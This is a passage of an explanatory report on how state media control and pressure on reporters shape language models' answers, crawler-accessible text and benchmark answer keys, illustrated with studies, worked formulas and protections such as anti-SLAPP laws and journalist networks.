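If Chinese state media influence commercial models, the influence should be strongest when people ask questions in Chinese. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

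The researchers then used AI judges to compare answers from more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap between languages.

Researchers' questions may differ from what people ask, so the team repeated the test with 952 real questions about Xi or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of Chinese political requests to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, and 30% asked for information or opinions. If people publish what ChatGPT writes, crawlers may collect the same slant again.

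### The audit of 37 countries

In the last of the six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that the country's own media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and politics, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

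In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were more critical.

The companies have since replaced the models in these audits, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. According to Good Authority, GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. The other findings also held for recent models from several companies.

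The newer models also seem to have memorised more. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher rates for models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 than for the original models, though part of this rise could come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text directly and could write up to four times as much. The scoring looked for the missing words anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply had more chances to match. These changes matter less when comparing phrases within one model, and the models still completed state media phrases more often than phrases from ordinary web pages.

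### An earlier comparison of two encyclopedias

Researchers found signs of this influence before chatbots became popular. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared language data from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with data from Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication. Baidu Baike requires editors to register their real names and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders.

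They used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They could then measure whether "democracy" is closer to words like "stability" or words like "chaos". The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favourable.

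| Subject | Compared with words common in propaganda | Compared with general positive and negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

The result for freedom depended on which words the researchers compared it with, but the results for democracy and the Communist Party did not. The results were mixed for dissidents and other people the party denounces, probably because Baidu Baike contained too little about them. Baidu Baike was 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia but had fewer pages linking to 12 of the 18 people tested. Someone looking only for hostile descriptions of dissidents could easily miss such omissions.

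Yang and Roberts then built programs that used each set of embeddings to label news headlines as positive or negative. With the best method, the Baidu Baike version was right 82.8% of the time and the Wikipedia version 81.6%, so comparing overall accuracy would not reveal a problem. But the two versions made different mistakes. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. One Baidu Baike version labelled it negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive.

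Censorship may not explain all of the difference, because the two encyclopedias also have different editors. Wikipedia is also an imperfect comparison because censorship affected it too. Zhang and Zhu found that China's earlier block on it had reduced contributions even from editors outside the country.

### Culture, later training and other explanations

The 37-country audit is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways that could affect what people write. For example, people might sincerely admire their government, or consider it rude to criticise leaders in public. A model trained on their writing could then give more favourable answers in their language even if nobody had censored anything.

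Waight and colleagues tested part of this explanation by asking about China and the United States in the same 37 languages. They found no link with press freedom, so the languages of less free countries do not simply produce more favourable answers about every government. The test does not rule out that people in those countries are more patriotic. In the Llama experiment, even general Chinese web pages made answers somewhat more favourable, which could reflect either culture or censorship that the researchers could not identify.

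The last stages of training could also contribute to the gap between a model's answers in different languages. After a model has learned from its corpus, developers train it to follow instructions and to handle political questions carefully. If they do this more thoroughly in English, the English answers could become more balanced while answers in other languages stay the same. Developers could also close the gap, for example by having the model work out every answer in English first, but the English answer might have its own slant.

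These studies also measured how favourable answers were, not whether they were true. A favourable answer about a government can be accurate, and an English answer can be unfairly hostile. To show that state media make models less accurate, researchers would need to ask questions whose answers they can check independently, such as how many people died in a particular accident.

Together, the six studies are good evidence that state control of the media affects commercial models. They provide less evidence about threats to individual reporters. A government script puts the same text in hundreds of newspapers, and models learn best from repetition. But a threatened reporter usually writes less, and researchers cannot search a corpus for a story that was never written or test whether a model has memorized it. The World Press Freedom Index takes journalists' safety into account, so intimidation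 may be part of the pattern across the 37 countries, but the audit cannot separate its effect from that of direct control.

### Following a single story

None of these studies traced how suppressing a particular story affected a model's answers. Researchers could test this with a page removed on a known date, such as the Wikipedia article about the ANI lawsuit, which was missing from October 2024 to May 2025. They could search open corpora from before, during and after that period for the article and any copies. They could then train two versions of a small model on corpora that differ only in whether they contain the article, and ask both about the lawsuit.

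With only one page, the two versions of the model would probably give the same answers, because models learn rare facts poorly. The researchers could then add copies or rewrites of the page until the answers differed. This would give a rough estimate of how many sources someone would have to silence to keep a fact out of a model of that size.

Stories that reporters never published are harder to study, but some can be recovered. When Mexican newsrooms passed dangerous stories to outlets in the United States, they created a record of what they had left out of their own pages. Researchers could include those stories in one version of a corpus and leave them out of another.

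### Live lookup

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a changed page long before a developer trains a model on it. If a newspaper changes a figure from "eleven" to "four" at noon, a chatbot that opens the page five minutes later may answer "four". The US government's revised page on vaccines and autism could have affected answers this quickly. A chatbot that searches can also pick up a correction as soon as the page is fixed, while a model that has learned a false figure in training may keep it until a developer trains it again.

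If the newspaper takes its story offline, a chatbot's search may find only the mill's press release, which mentions "a brief interruption to production". The chatbot can summarise the release accurately and still mislead readers about the accident.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested how much the pages supplied to a model affect its answers. Its researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country various disputed territories belong to. They gave the models pages from the state media of the countries involved, pages from Wikipedia, or no pages. State media pages moved the answers towards the publishing country's claims, especially when they came from English-language outlets aimed at foreign readers.

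The researchers also report that state media made the answers less factual. Agreement with their reference answers fell in eight of 16 comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. But the reference answers came from Wikipedia, so this measures agreement with Wikipedia more than factual accuracy. It also favors models that were given Wikipedia pages.

Another finding, which depends less on Wikipedia, is that every model answered more consistently across languages when each question came with pages from all the countries that claimed the territory. The comparison was a condition in which a question in Russian came only with pages from Russian outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only with pages from Ukrainian ones. The mixed pages also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate by that standard.

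The models in this experiment are now old, and an ordinary search engine would usually return other sources besides state media. The experiment is therefore most relevant to languages in which one government's outlets dominate the web.

### Reliable publishers that block AI crawlers

Many news publishers ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, using a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers they don't want. Compliance is voluntary, though the major AI crawlers generally respect these requests. Publishers mostly do this to protect their copyright and income, so it is not pressure as this report defines it. But it can remove from training data the reports that would have contradicted a pressured or state-controlled source.

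Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that an independent rating organisation had judged unreliable. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Part of the difference may come from size, because the reputable sites tend to be more popular and may have more staff to manage crawler access.

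Other counts vary with the sites and crawlers they include. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites it follows block Common Crawl's crawler. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of about 100 of the biggest news sites in Britain and the United States block at least one training crawler. Search Engine Journal reports that 71% of the same group also block at least one crawler that fetches pages for live answers. Blocking is rare outside the news business. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found an opt-out on only about 1.3% of the websites it could reach.

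Suppose 60 reputable sites and 40 misinformation sites each publish one page about an event. If 60% of the reputable sites and 9% of the misinformation sites block every crawler, about 24 reputable pages and 36 misinformation pages remain available to crawlers. Blocking alone has reduced the reputable share from 60% to 40%. The real effect is probably smaller because many sites block only some crawlers, AI companies pay for some publishers' archives, and Common Crawl keeps pages it collected before a site started blocking it.

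There is also good evidence that losing these publishers has little effect on a model's test scores. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a corpus with and without the sites that had opted out. Removing those sites cut the text by 8%, but the average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, from 42.5% to 42.8%. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%. The model without the news sites did no worse on questions about political claims and recent changes to Wikipedia.

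Removing the opted-out sites made the models worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately falsified claims. In a separate test, medical knowledge also declined when the major medical publishers were removed. The weaker resistance to falsified claims is more worrying than the stable average suggests, because a model would need that resistance if somebody had pressured one of its sources.

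Fan and colleagues think the average held up because other sites republish the news. After they removed the opted-out sites, which included *The New York Times*, the share of documents containing a long passage that matched the newspaper fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. These copies can also preserve a story after its original publisher withdraws it under pressure. They help most with stories that many sites copied. If only the regional newspaper reported the mill accident and no other site republished the story, withdrawing the page or blocking the crawler is enough to keep it out of the corpus.

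## When the test answers contain the same error as the model

If the mill accident injured eleven workers but a model has learned that it injured four, a test can expose the mistake only if its answer key lists eleven. People who write tests often take their answers from the same newspapers and encyclopedias that models learn from. If the test writer also found "four", the test will mark the model's wrong answer as correct.

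### Where answer keys come from

FACTS Parametric, a Google test of what models know without searching the web, has 2,104 short questions, such as the boiling point of a particular chemical. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how the team made the answer key:

1. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question using web search. The team kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the results supported the answer.
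2. Five other models tried the question without search. If any of them gave the same answer, the team dropped the question as too easy.
3. Three people checked each remaining answer against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed it. If they found no such page, the team dropped the question. They marked an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it or if the topic was disputed, and the team then corrected or discarded the question.

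The team required Wikipedia because models have almost certainly trained on it. This makes sense for a test of memory, but it gives the answer key and the models a shared source. If a Wikipedia article contains a false figure that no other site contradicts, all three checkers could approve it, and a model that reproduces it from memory will score a point. The second step gives some protection, since a very widespread error would probably have reached at least one of the five models.

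SimpleQA, the older OpenAI test that Haas and colleagues cleaned up, also uses Wikipedia as a source for about 3,500 of its 4,300 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025). During the clean-up, they removed 809 questions because the sources included publishers that restrict AI crawlers. A newspaper that blocks crawlers can therefore disappear from both the training data and the test.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC* from 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked. An annotator read each fact-check, turned its reasoning into questions and answered them from other web pages. The annotator then chose a verdict (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence), which could differ from the fact-checker's. A second annotator, who saw only the questions and answers, also chose a verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and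 the team discarded the claim if the disagreement remained.

This procedure catches verdicts that do not follow from the evidence, but it is less likely to catch missing evidence, because annotators started with the documents the fact-checker had linked. If the mill has pressured the hospital into withholding its admissions list, both annotators may honestly choose "not enough evidence" for the owner's claim that nobody was hurt. A model that correctly calls the claim false then loses a point.

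Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that the labels carry the biases of journalists and annotators. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). A 2025 competition added 1,000 new test claims (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). The 2026 competition used 1,297 claims about images, also from fact-checking articles (*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

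Other tests rely on expert judgment. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) introduced OpenAI's test of how well chatbots help clinicians. Each of the test's 525 cases has a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary of the work, each item is worth between −10 and +10 points. One physician writes the conversation and the rubric, another reviews them independently, and a final review settles any ambiguities. At least three physicians work on each case.

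Physicians can draw on their training and their experience with patients, so they depend less than other test writers on what is online. But they read the same journals and guidelines. If a manufacturer has suppressed a trial that found a side effect, three physicians may agree on a rubric that leaves the side effect out. Readers would have trouble tracing the omission because, as *GAPS* (2025) points out, the original HealthBench does not formally link its rubrics to the medical evidence.

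### How a wrong key can reverse a ranking

A mistake in the answer key does the most damage when some models repeat it and others do not. Suppose a test has 2,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and the key is wrong on 100 of them. Models A and B both answer 95% of the other 1,900 correctly. On those 100, A gives the key's wrong answer 90 times and B gives it 10 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
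|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 1,900 good questions | 1,805 | 1,805 |
| Bad questions on which it repeats the key's error | 90 | 10 |
| Bad questions it really gets right | 10 | 90 |
| Test score | 94.75% | 90.75% |
| True accuracy | 90.75% | 94.75% |

The test puts A four points ahead, but B is really four points better.

To get the general formula, let e be the share of questions on which the key is wrong, and s the share of those errors that a model repeats. Both models' results on the good questions count equally towards the score and the true accuracy, so they cancel out. On the bad questions, the model gains e × s in score for repeating errors, while its true accuracy gains e × (1 − s) for avoiding them. The difference is

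Score − true accuracy = e × s − e × (1 − s) = e(2s − 1)

The gap for A is 0.05 × 0.8, so its score is four points too high, while B's is four points too low. The test overstates a model's accuracy if the model repeats more than half of the key's errors. If questions have more than two possible answers, a model can also give a wrong answer that differs from the key's. The gap is then e(s − t), where t is the share of questions with a wrong key answer that the model gets right.

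If the answer key's errors are random, such as typing slips, a good model is unlikely to repeat them. Every good model loses about five points, so the scores are too low but the ranking is roughly right. Shared errors instead favor the model that learned most thoroughly from the faulty record. In the example, B would have to score 4.2 points higher than A on the good questions to match A's overall score.

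Developers also use test scores to decide what to train on. If they train one model on a corpus that includes the pages reporting eleven injuries and another on the same corpus without those pages, the second model will score higher on a test whose answer key gives the number as four.

Pressure has probably changed far fewer than 5% of the answers in a general test. If it had changed five of the 2,000, the gap could be at most a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to notice. The problem would be much larger in a test on a subject whose sources are under pressure, such as crime in northern Mexico.

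### When ten sources count as one

A careful test writer might check more sources and find ten newspapers that all print "four". Ten identical mistakes would be very unlikely if each paper had sent its own reporter to the hospital. But if all ten copied one news agency's report, they provide no more evidence than that report, and the mill's owner had to pressure only the agency.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula for this problem when several AI models judge the same answers, and it applies equally well to newspapers. If n sources make errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), they provide about as much independent information as

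n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

sources. Ten newspapers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent ones. Adding more papers helps less and less, and at that correlation no number of them is worth more than five.

The formula does not give the chance that a majority is wrong, but a simple model does. Suppose each newspaper gets 10% of its stories wrong. For a share c of stories, every paper copies the same agency report, which is also wrong 10% of the time. For the rest, each paper investigates independently. The correlation between any two papers' errors is then c, and the majority is wrong with probability

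0.1 × c + (1 − c) × M

where M is the chance that most of the papers are wrong when they work independently. With three papers, M is 2.8%.

| Share of stories copied | One paper | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the newspapers never copy stories, going from one newspaper to nine cuts the error rate by a factor of about 100. If they copy half of their stories, adding those eight newspapers only halves the error rate, and adding more barely reduces it further. A test writer who adds sources therefore needs to know whether they have separate reporters.

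Even this table may be too optimistic about stories written under pressure. If the mill's owner is a major client, an agency that is wrong on 10% of all stories could be wrong on nearly every story about the mill. A majority vote among papers that copy the agency would then almost always be wrong about the mill.

The same applies to the people who check answers. Three checkers who type the same question into the same search engine will probably read the same page. Their agreement helps rule out a misreading, but does little to show that the page is right.

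### How often answer keys are wrong

Well-known answer keys contain many errors. MMLU is a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used an earlier expert review that had flagged 374 (6.25%) of the 5,984 questions covered by both the review and the paper. The rate was 4.7% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 7.0% in other subjects.

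The clean-up of SimpleQA gives a less direct figure. Haas and colleagues removed 145 (12%) of the last 1,218 questions they checked for conflicting sources. Some of these were ambiguous rather than wrong, and the team also corrected the answers to other questions that it kept.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, had more serious problems. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts and AI models reviewed the questions, and experts repaired those they could. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the question or the explanation, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

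The results also give rough evidence that the models repeated few of the answer key's errors. On questions where the reviewers had revised the wording or the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 14% with the original version and 52% with the revised one, and other models improved by similar amounts. Most of the original errors therefore seem closer to random slips than to Model A's mistakes, though part of the improvement may come from clearer questions.

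The review was also better at finding errors that models did not share. Zhai and colleagues used several models to flag questions where the models' answers differed from the key. If a model had learned the same falsehood that was in the key, its answer would have matched, and only the human experts could have caught the error. The repairs were limited to mathematics, science, medicine and computing, where experts can settle the answer objectively. Of the humanities and social science questions that did not pass the first review, fewer than 30% had answers that the reviewers could confirm, and most of the rest were uncertain.

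A test and a model can share an error for reasons that have nothing to do with pressure. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that many answers in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, treat percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year. A sum of $100 that grows by 10% a year reaches $121 after two years, but someone making this mistake would answer $120. On these questions, a model with the same misconception would score higher than one that calculated correctly.

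Errors can also spread between tests. Land and Bikel (2026) report in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers copy answers from old tests into new ones without correcting them. A developer who sees a model do well on both tests may take the second result as independent confirmation, even though both answer keys contain the same mistakes.

### How often fact-checkers agree

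*FACTors* (2025) describes a comparison of 749 claims that two American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, had both checked. Their verdicts differed on 228 claims, or 30% (*FACTors* gives 6.5%). But the outlets use different rating scales, and after the researchers adjusted for this, only one real conflict remained. In another set of 142 overlapping fact-checks, 97 (68%) had the same verdict. These figures suggest that measured disagreement depends a lot on how researchers match up ratings such as "mostly false" and "mixture".

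Annotators also disagree with each other. When a second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues calculated an agreement score of 0.619, where 0 is the level expected from random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. With four possible verdicts, that score means the two groups chose the same verdict for about 71% of the claims.

High agreement can be a sign of accuracy or of copying. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) studied posts on Twitter, now X, that several users had checked. An average of 97.9% of users who replied with links to professional fact-checks agreed with the majority verdict on a post, compared with 83.1% of those who wrote their own Community Notes. Professional fact-checkers may be more consistent, but several users can also link to the same article, which would raise agreement too.

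These studies found mistakes in answer keys and disagreements between fact-checkers, but none shows that pressure caused them. Careless labelling, ambiguous questions and copying can explain the mistakes in the keys without any threat to a source. To check for pressure, an auditor would have to trace each wrong answer back to the page it came from and find out why that page was wrong.

### The objection that most questions are uncontroversial

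Pressure on sources probably has little effect on the overall scores that companies advertise, because most test questions are about facts that nobody is threatened over. For example, FACTS Parametric includes a question about the boiling point of triphosgene, and SimpleQA originally had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

This is a good objection, but it also limits what those scores can show. Test makers keep their questions uncontroversial partly by removing disputed ones, as the FACTS team did. A model could score 95% on the remaining questions and still be unreliable about massacres, corruption or contested territory, because few of the test's questions cover them.

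Removing disputed questions from a test can also favour those who applied pressure successfully. A checker would throw out a question about the mill if half of the local papers still contradicted the mill's press release, but might keep it, with the mill's answer marked as correct, if none did. If nobody reported the accident, the test usually has no question about it, so selective omission affects the test as well as the training text.

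Test answers are most likely to share a model's error on subjects where somebody powerful cares about the answer and few independent sources exist. These subjects include deaths in conflicts, wrongdoing by officials and companies, politics in countries with little press freedom, and disputed health claims. AVeriTeC is more exposed to this problem than FACTS Parametric because its claims come from fact-checkers, who mostly choose claims that someone has reason to dispute. Forecasting tests that take their answers from settled bets are also more exposed.

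### AI graders

A person can mark a one-word answer quickly, but marking thousands of long answers is expensive, so developers usually use another model to do it. When the questions are short and factual, the grading model is unlikely to add errors of its own. In FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with the answer key, so it doesn't need to have learned the fact itself. Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of models from three companies produced the same ranking.

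Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the answers that the human checkers reviewed, and Gemini models took the top two places on the test. They may simply be more accurate than their competitors. But if a false answer got past the checkers, a Gemini model would probably be among the most likely to repeat it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grading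 model, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. The questions came from MMLU. If about 6% of the answers in its answer key are wrong, a model that scores 90% appears to miss ten questions in every hundred but could be right on up to six of them. Two good models that both gave the right answer to such a question would count as making the same mistake. This could partly explain why the best models seem to share the most errors.

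More recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain and colleagues asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the earlier formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using graders from three companies therefore adds much less protection than it seems to.

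Medical tests use graders to decide whether an answer satisfies each item on a physician's rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these decisions from the original HealthBench and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Disagreement was more likely when the question left out information the physicians needed, but not when the medical evidence was uncertain. Differences in how strict individual physicians were mattered very little.

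AI graders do well by this standard. On a sample of 3,000 graded examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) measured the agreement of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with physicians at 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 for physicians' agreement with one another. These scores are reasonable evidence that the model grades as well as a physician, but the model and the physicians would also agree if they had all relied on the same mistaken guideline.

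Graders can do the most harm when they have no key or rubric and must judge whether an answer is true. If a grader has learned that the mill accident injured four workers, it will mark "eleven" as wrong. The formula for the gap still applies, where e is the grader's error rate and s is the share of its errors that the tested model repeats. Since models tend to make the same mistakes, s may be high.

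The studies of AI graders do not establish that graders make the same errors because they share a training record. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made many of the same errors, but its data could not separate shared training from the other explanations it lists. Researchers could test this explanation with car recalls, because the US government's list gives the right answers. They could ask graders to mark claims about recalls that newspapers covered widely and recalls that they mostly ignored, then check whether the graders share more mistakes about the ignored ones.

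## What can protect sources and make AI data more reliable

The US government's list of car recalls is a good check on newspapers, and on AI systems that learned from them, because carmakers cannot shorten it by withdrawing their advertising. There is no such list for most of the facts that people threaten reporters over. Other newsrooms, lawyers and funders can make a source harder to silence, which prevents the first two steps of the argument. Betting exchanges can give people less reason to try to silence a source. AI developers can work on the later steps by recognising when several reports share an origin and by keeping what a source later withdraws. Of all these measures, laws against abusive lawsuits have the best evidence that they work.

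### Continuing a threatened reporter's work

Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network founded in 2017, lets threatened reporters store their material in its SafeBox system, which over 250 reporters use. If one of them is killed, jailed or abducted, colleagues elsewhere finish the investigation and publish it through more than 130 outlets.

The aim is to make an attack pointless. Let G be what the attacker gains if the story dies, q the chance that others publish it anyway, D the damage from the wider publicity, and C the cost of the attack. An attack is worthwhile only if

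(1 − q) × G − q × D > C

Suppose G is 100, D is 50 and C is 20. If the reporter works alone and q is 0, the left side is 100, which is more than C, so the attack is worthwhile. If q is 60%, the left side falls to 40 − 30 = 10, which is less than C, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. The arrangement deters attackers only if they know about it, so members can announce it. An Ecuadorian editor in the network says several politicians told him that they "now think twice before trying to silence us".

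In early 2026, Forbidden Stories' *Exclusive Global Survey* asked 204 threatened journalists in 53 countries which of three responses their attackers would fear most. Of these journalists, 68% chose a global investigation by journalists, 17% legal action and 15% statements by campaign groups. Their low opinion of legal action is understandable, since 77% had received threats from officials, politicians or the police, and 88% had either not filed a complaint or filed one without result.

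The respondents were guessing what their attackers fear, and 159 of the 204 belonged to the network whose approach did best in the survey. Their reports about their own work are more useful. Seventy members, or 44% of those who answered, said the network had enabled them to pursue investigations that would otherwise have been too dangerous. The survey also found that 65% had noticed a change after announcing their membership, such as fewer threats. But press freedom groups refer reporters to the network after an attack, when threats may be at their worst, so some of the threats might have stopped anyway. Comparing members with similar reporters who are waiting to join would help show whether membership reduces threats.

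Dozens of newsrooms are unlikely to take up a story as small as the mill accident. When they do publish an investigation, it is more likely to reach readers and AI models, but it is still only one investigation, and any mistake in it appears in every outlet that publishes it.

### Unsigned stories and legal defence funds

A newspaper can protect a reporter more cheaply by leaving off the name, as *Reforma* did with some of its most detailed crime stories. The newspaper can still be sued or lose advertising, and in a newsroom of three people, leaving off the name does little to hide who wrote the story. Ten reporters at several outlets are better protected if they all sign the same story, because an attacker cannot tell which of them to blame. Both methods make it harder for readers to notice a writer's conflict of interest.

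A legal defence fund helps with threats that cost money to fight. In the earlier example, an editor dropped a story worth $10,000 because publishing it had an expected cost of $11,000, of which $6,000 came from a possible lawsuit. If a fund promises to pay 90% of the defence, the expected legal cost falls to $600 and the total to $5,600, so the editor runs the story. The fund pays nothing unless the mill sues, so it can protect many newspapers at once, though several large lawsuits in the same year could exhaust it.

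Most of the evidence for these funds comes from people they have helped. Media Defence's *2025 Journalist Impact Survey* quotes a Nigerian journalist who could not have hired a lawyer without help and said that "the consequences would have been fatal". Media Defence both paid for the help and collected the feedback, and the feedback does not measure how much more its clients published. Some security researchers gave in to legal threats because they had no lawyer, which is another reason to expect funds to work.

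### Laws against abusive lawsuits

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is meant to intimidate or exhaust a critic rather than to win. Anti-SLAPP laws typically let a court dismiss a weak claim early, pause the expensive exchange of evidence while it decides, and make a losing plaintiff pay the critic's legal fees. In 2003 the retailer Sharper Image sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a review that called its air purifier ineffective. A court dismissed the suit the next year under California's anti-SLAPP law and awarded the publisher $525,000 in legal fees, according to *When Speaking Freely Pays* (Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that defending a SLAPP typically costs about $39,000.

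Forty US states and the District of Columbia have passed such laws at different times since 1992, so researchers can compare companies in states that had just adopted one with companies in states that had not. Guernsey and colleagues review studies that found fewer and shorter SLAPPs after adoption. Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found that media coverage became more negative. Lee, Ng and colleagues, in *Freedom of expression protection and corporate concealment*, concluded that the laws probably help reporters, employees and investors who bet against a company's shares to reveal bad news. Unlike the surveys of threatened journalists, this research measured what people published.

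More negative coverage isn't necessarily more accurate, and critics warn that these laws also protect false accusations. Guernsey and colleagues offer indirect evidence on this. They estimated the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares, which can rise when investors suspect hidden problems or cannot tell which news is reliable. After a state adopted a law, that return fell by about 0.46 percentage points, from an average of 6.6%. It would more likely have risen if the laws had mainly led to more false claims. Chen, Ke and Kuang (2026), in *Silencing Pollution*, found that companies' toxic emissions also fell, which suggests that companies took the added scrutiny seriously. Neither study checked whether particular stories were true.

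*Consumer Reports* had a wealthy opponent, but sometimes the publisher is the stronger side. *New York's Anti-SLAPP Act* (2026), an article on a law firm's website, objects that many people who sue for defamation are private individuals facing large media companies. If a newspaper falsely blamed a worker for the mill accident, the risk of having to pay the newspaper's legal fees might stop the worker from suing to correct the record.

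The European Union adopted a directive against SLAPPs in April 2024. It is often called Daphne's law, after the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, who faced 48 abusive legal cases when she was murdered in 2017. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write it into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final laws in only seven of the 26 states the directive binds: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive* puts the number at zero, perhaps because it counts only states that have carried out the directive in full. In July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Italy and Spain, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over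 Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

The directive's requirements apply only to cross-border cases, so even a state that meets them may protect few journalists. Such cases made up 8.5% of the European SLAPPs documented between 2010 and 2024, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*. The law professor Justin Borg-Barthet told the European Parliament in November 2026 that several states had done only the minimum, according to Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*. Granchet's *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (2026) reports that France's decree disappointed free-speech advocates.

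Other countries are going further. Austria's bill also covers domestic cases, although press groups want tougher penalties and protection against criminal defamation cases (Komarova (2026), in *Austria*). A parliamentary committee approved the bill on 2 December (APA-OTS (2026), *Paket gegen SLAPP-Klagen*). Britain's current protections cover only reporting on economic crime, but the government has backed a bill that would extend them to everything in the public interest. A court could then dismiss a SLAPP early unless the claimant showed that it was likely to succeed (Ministry of Justice (2026), *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny*).

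European states are adopting these laws at different times, so researchers will be able to repeat the American comparisons there.

### Changing what a bet depends on

A betting exchange can reduce gamblers' incentive to threaten journalists by making it harder for one report to decide a bet. A law against SLAPPs, which are lawsuits meant to silence critics, would not have helped Emanuel Fabian, because the gamblers who threatened him were not going to sue.

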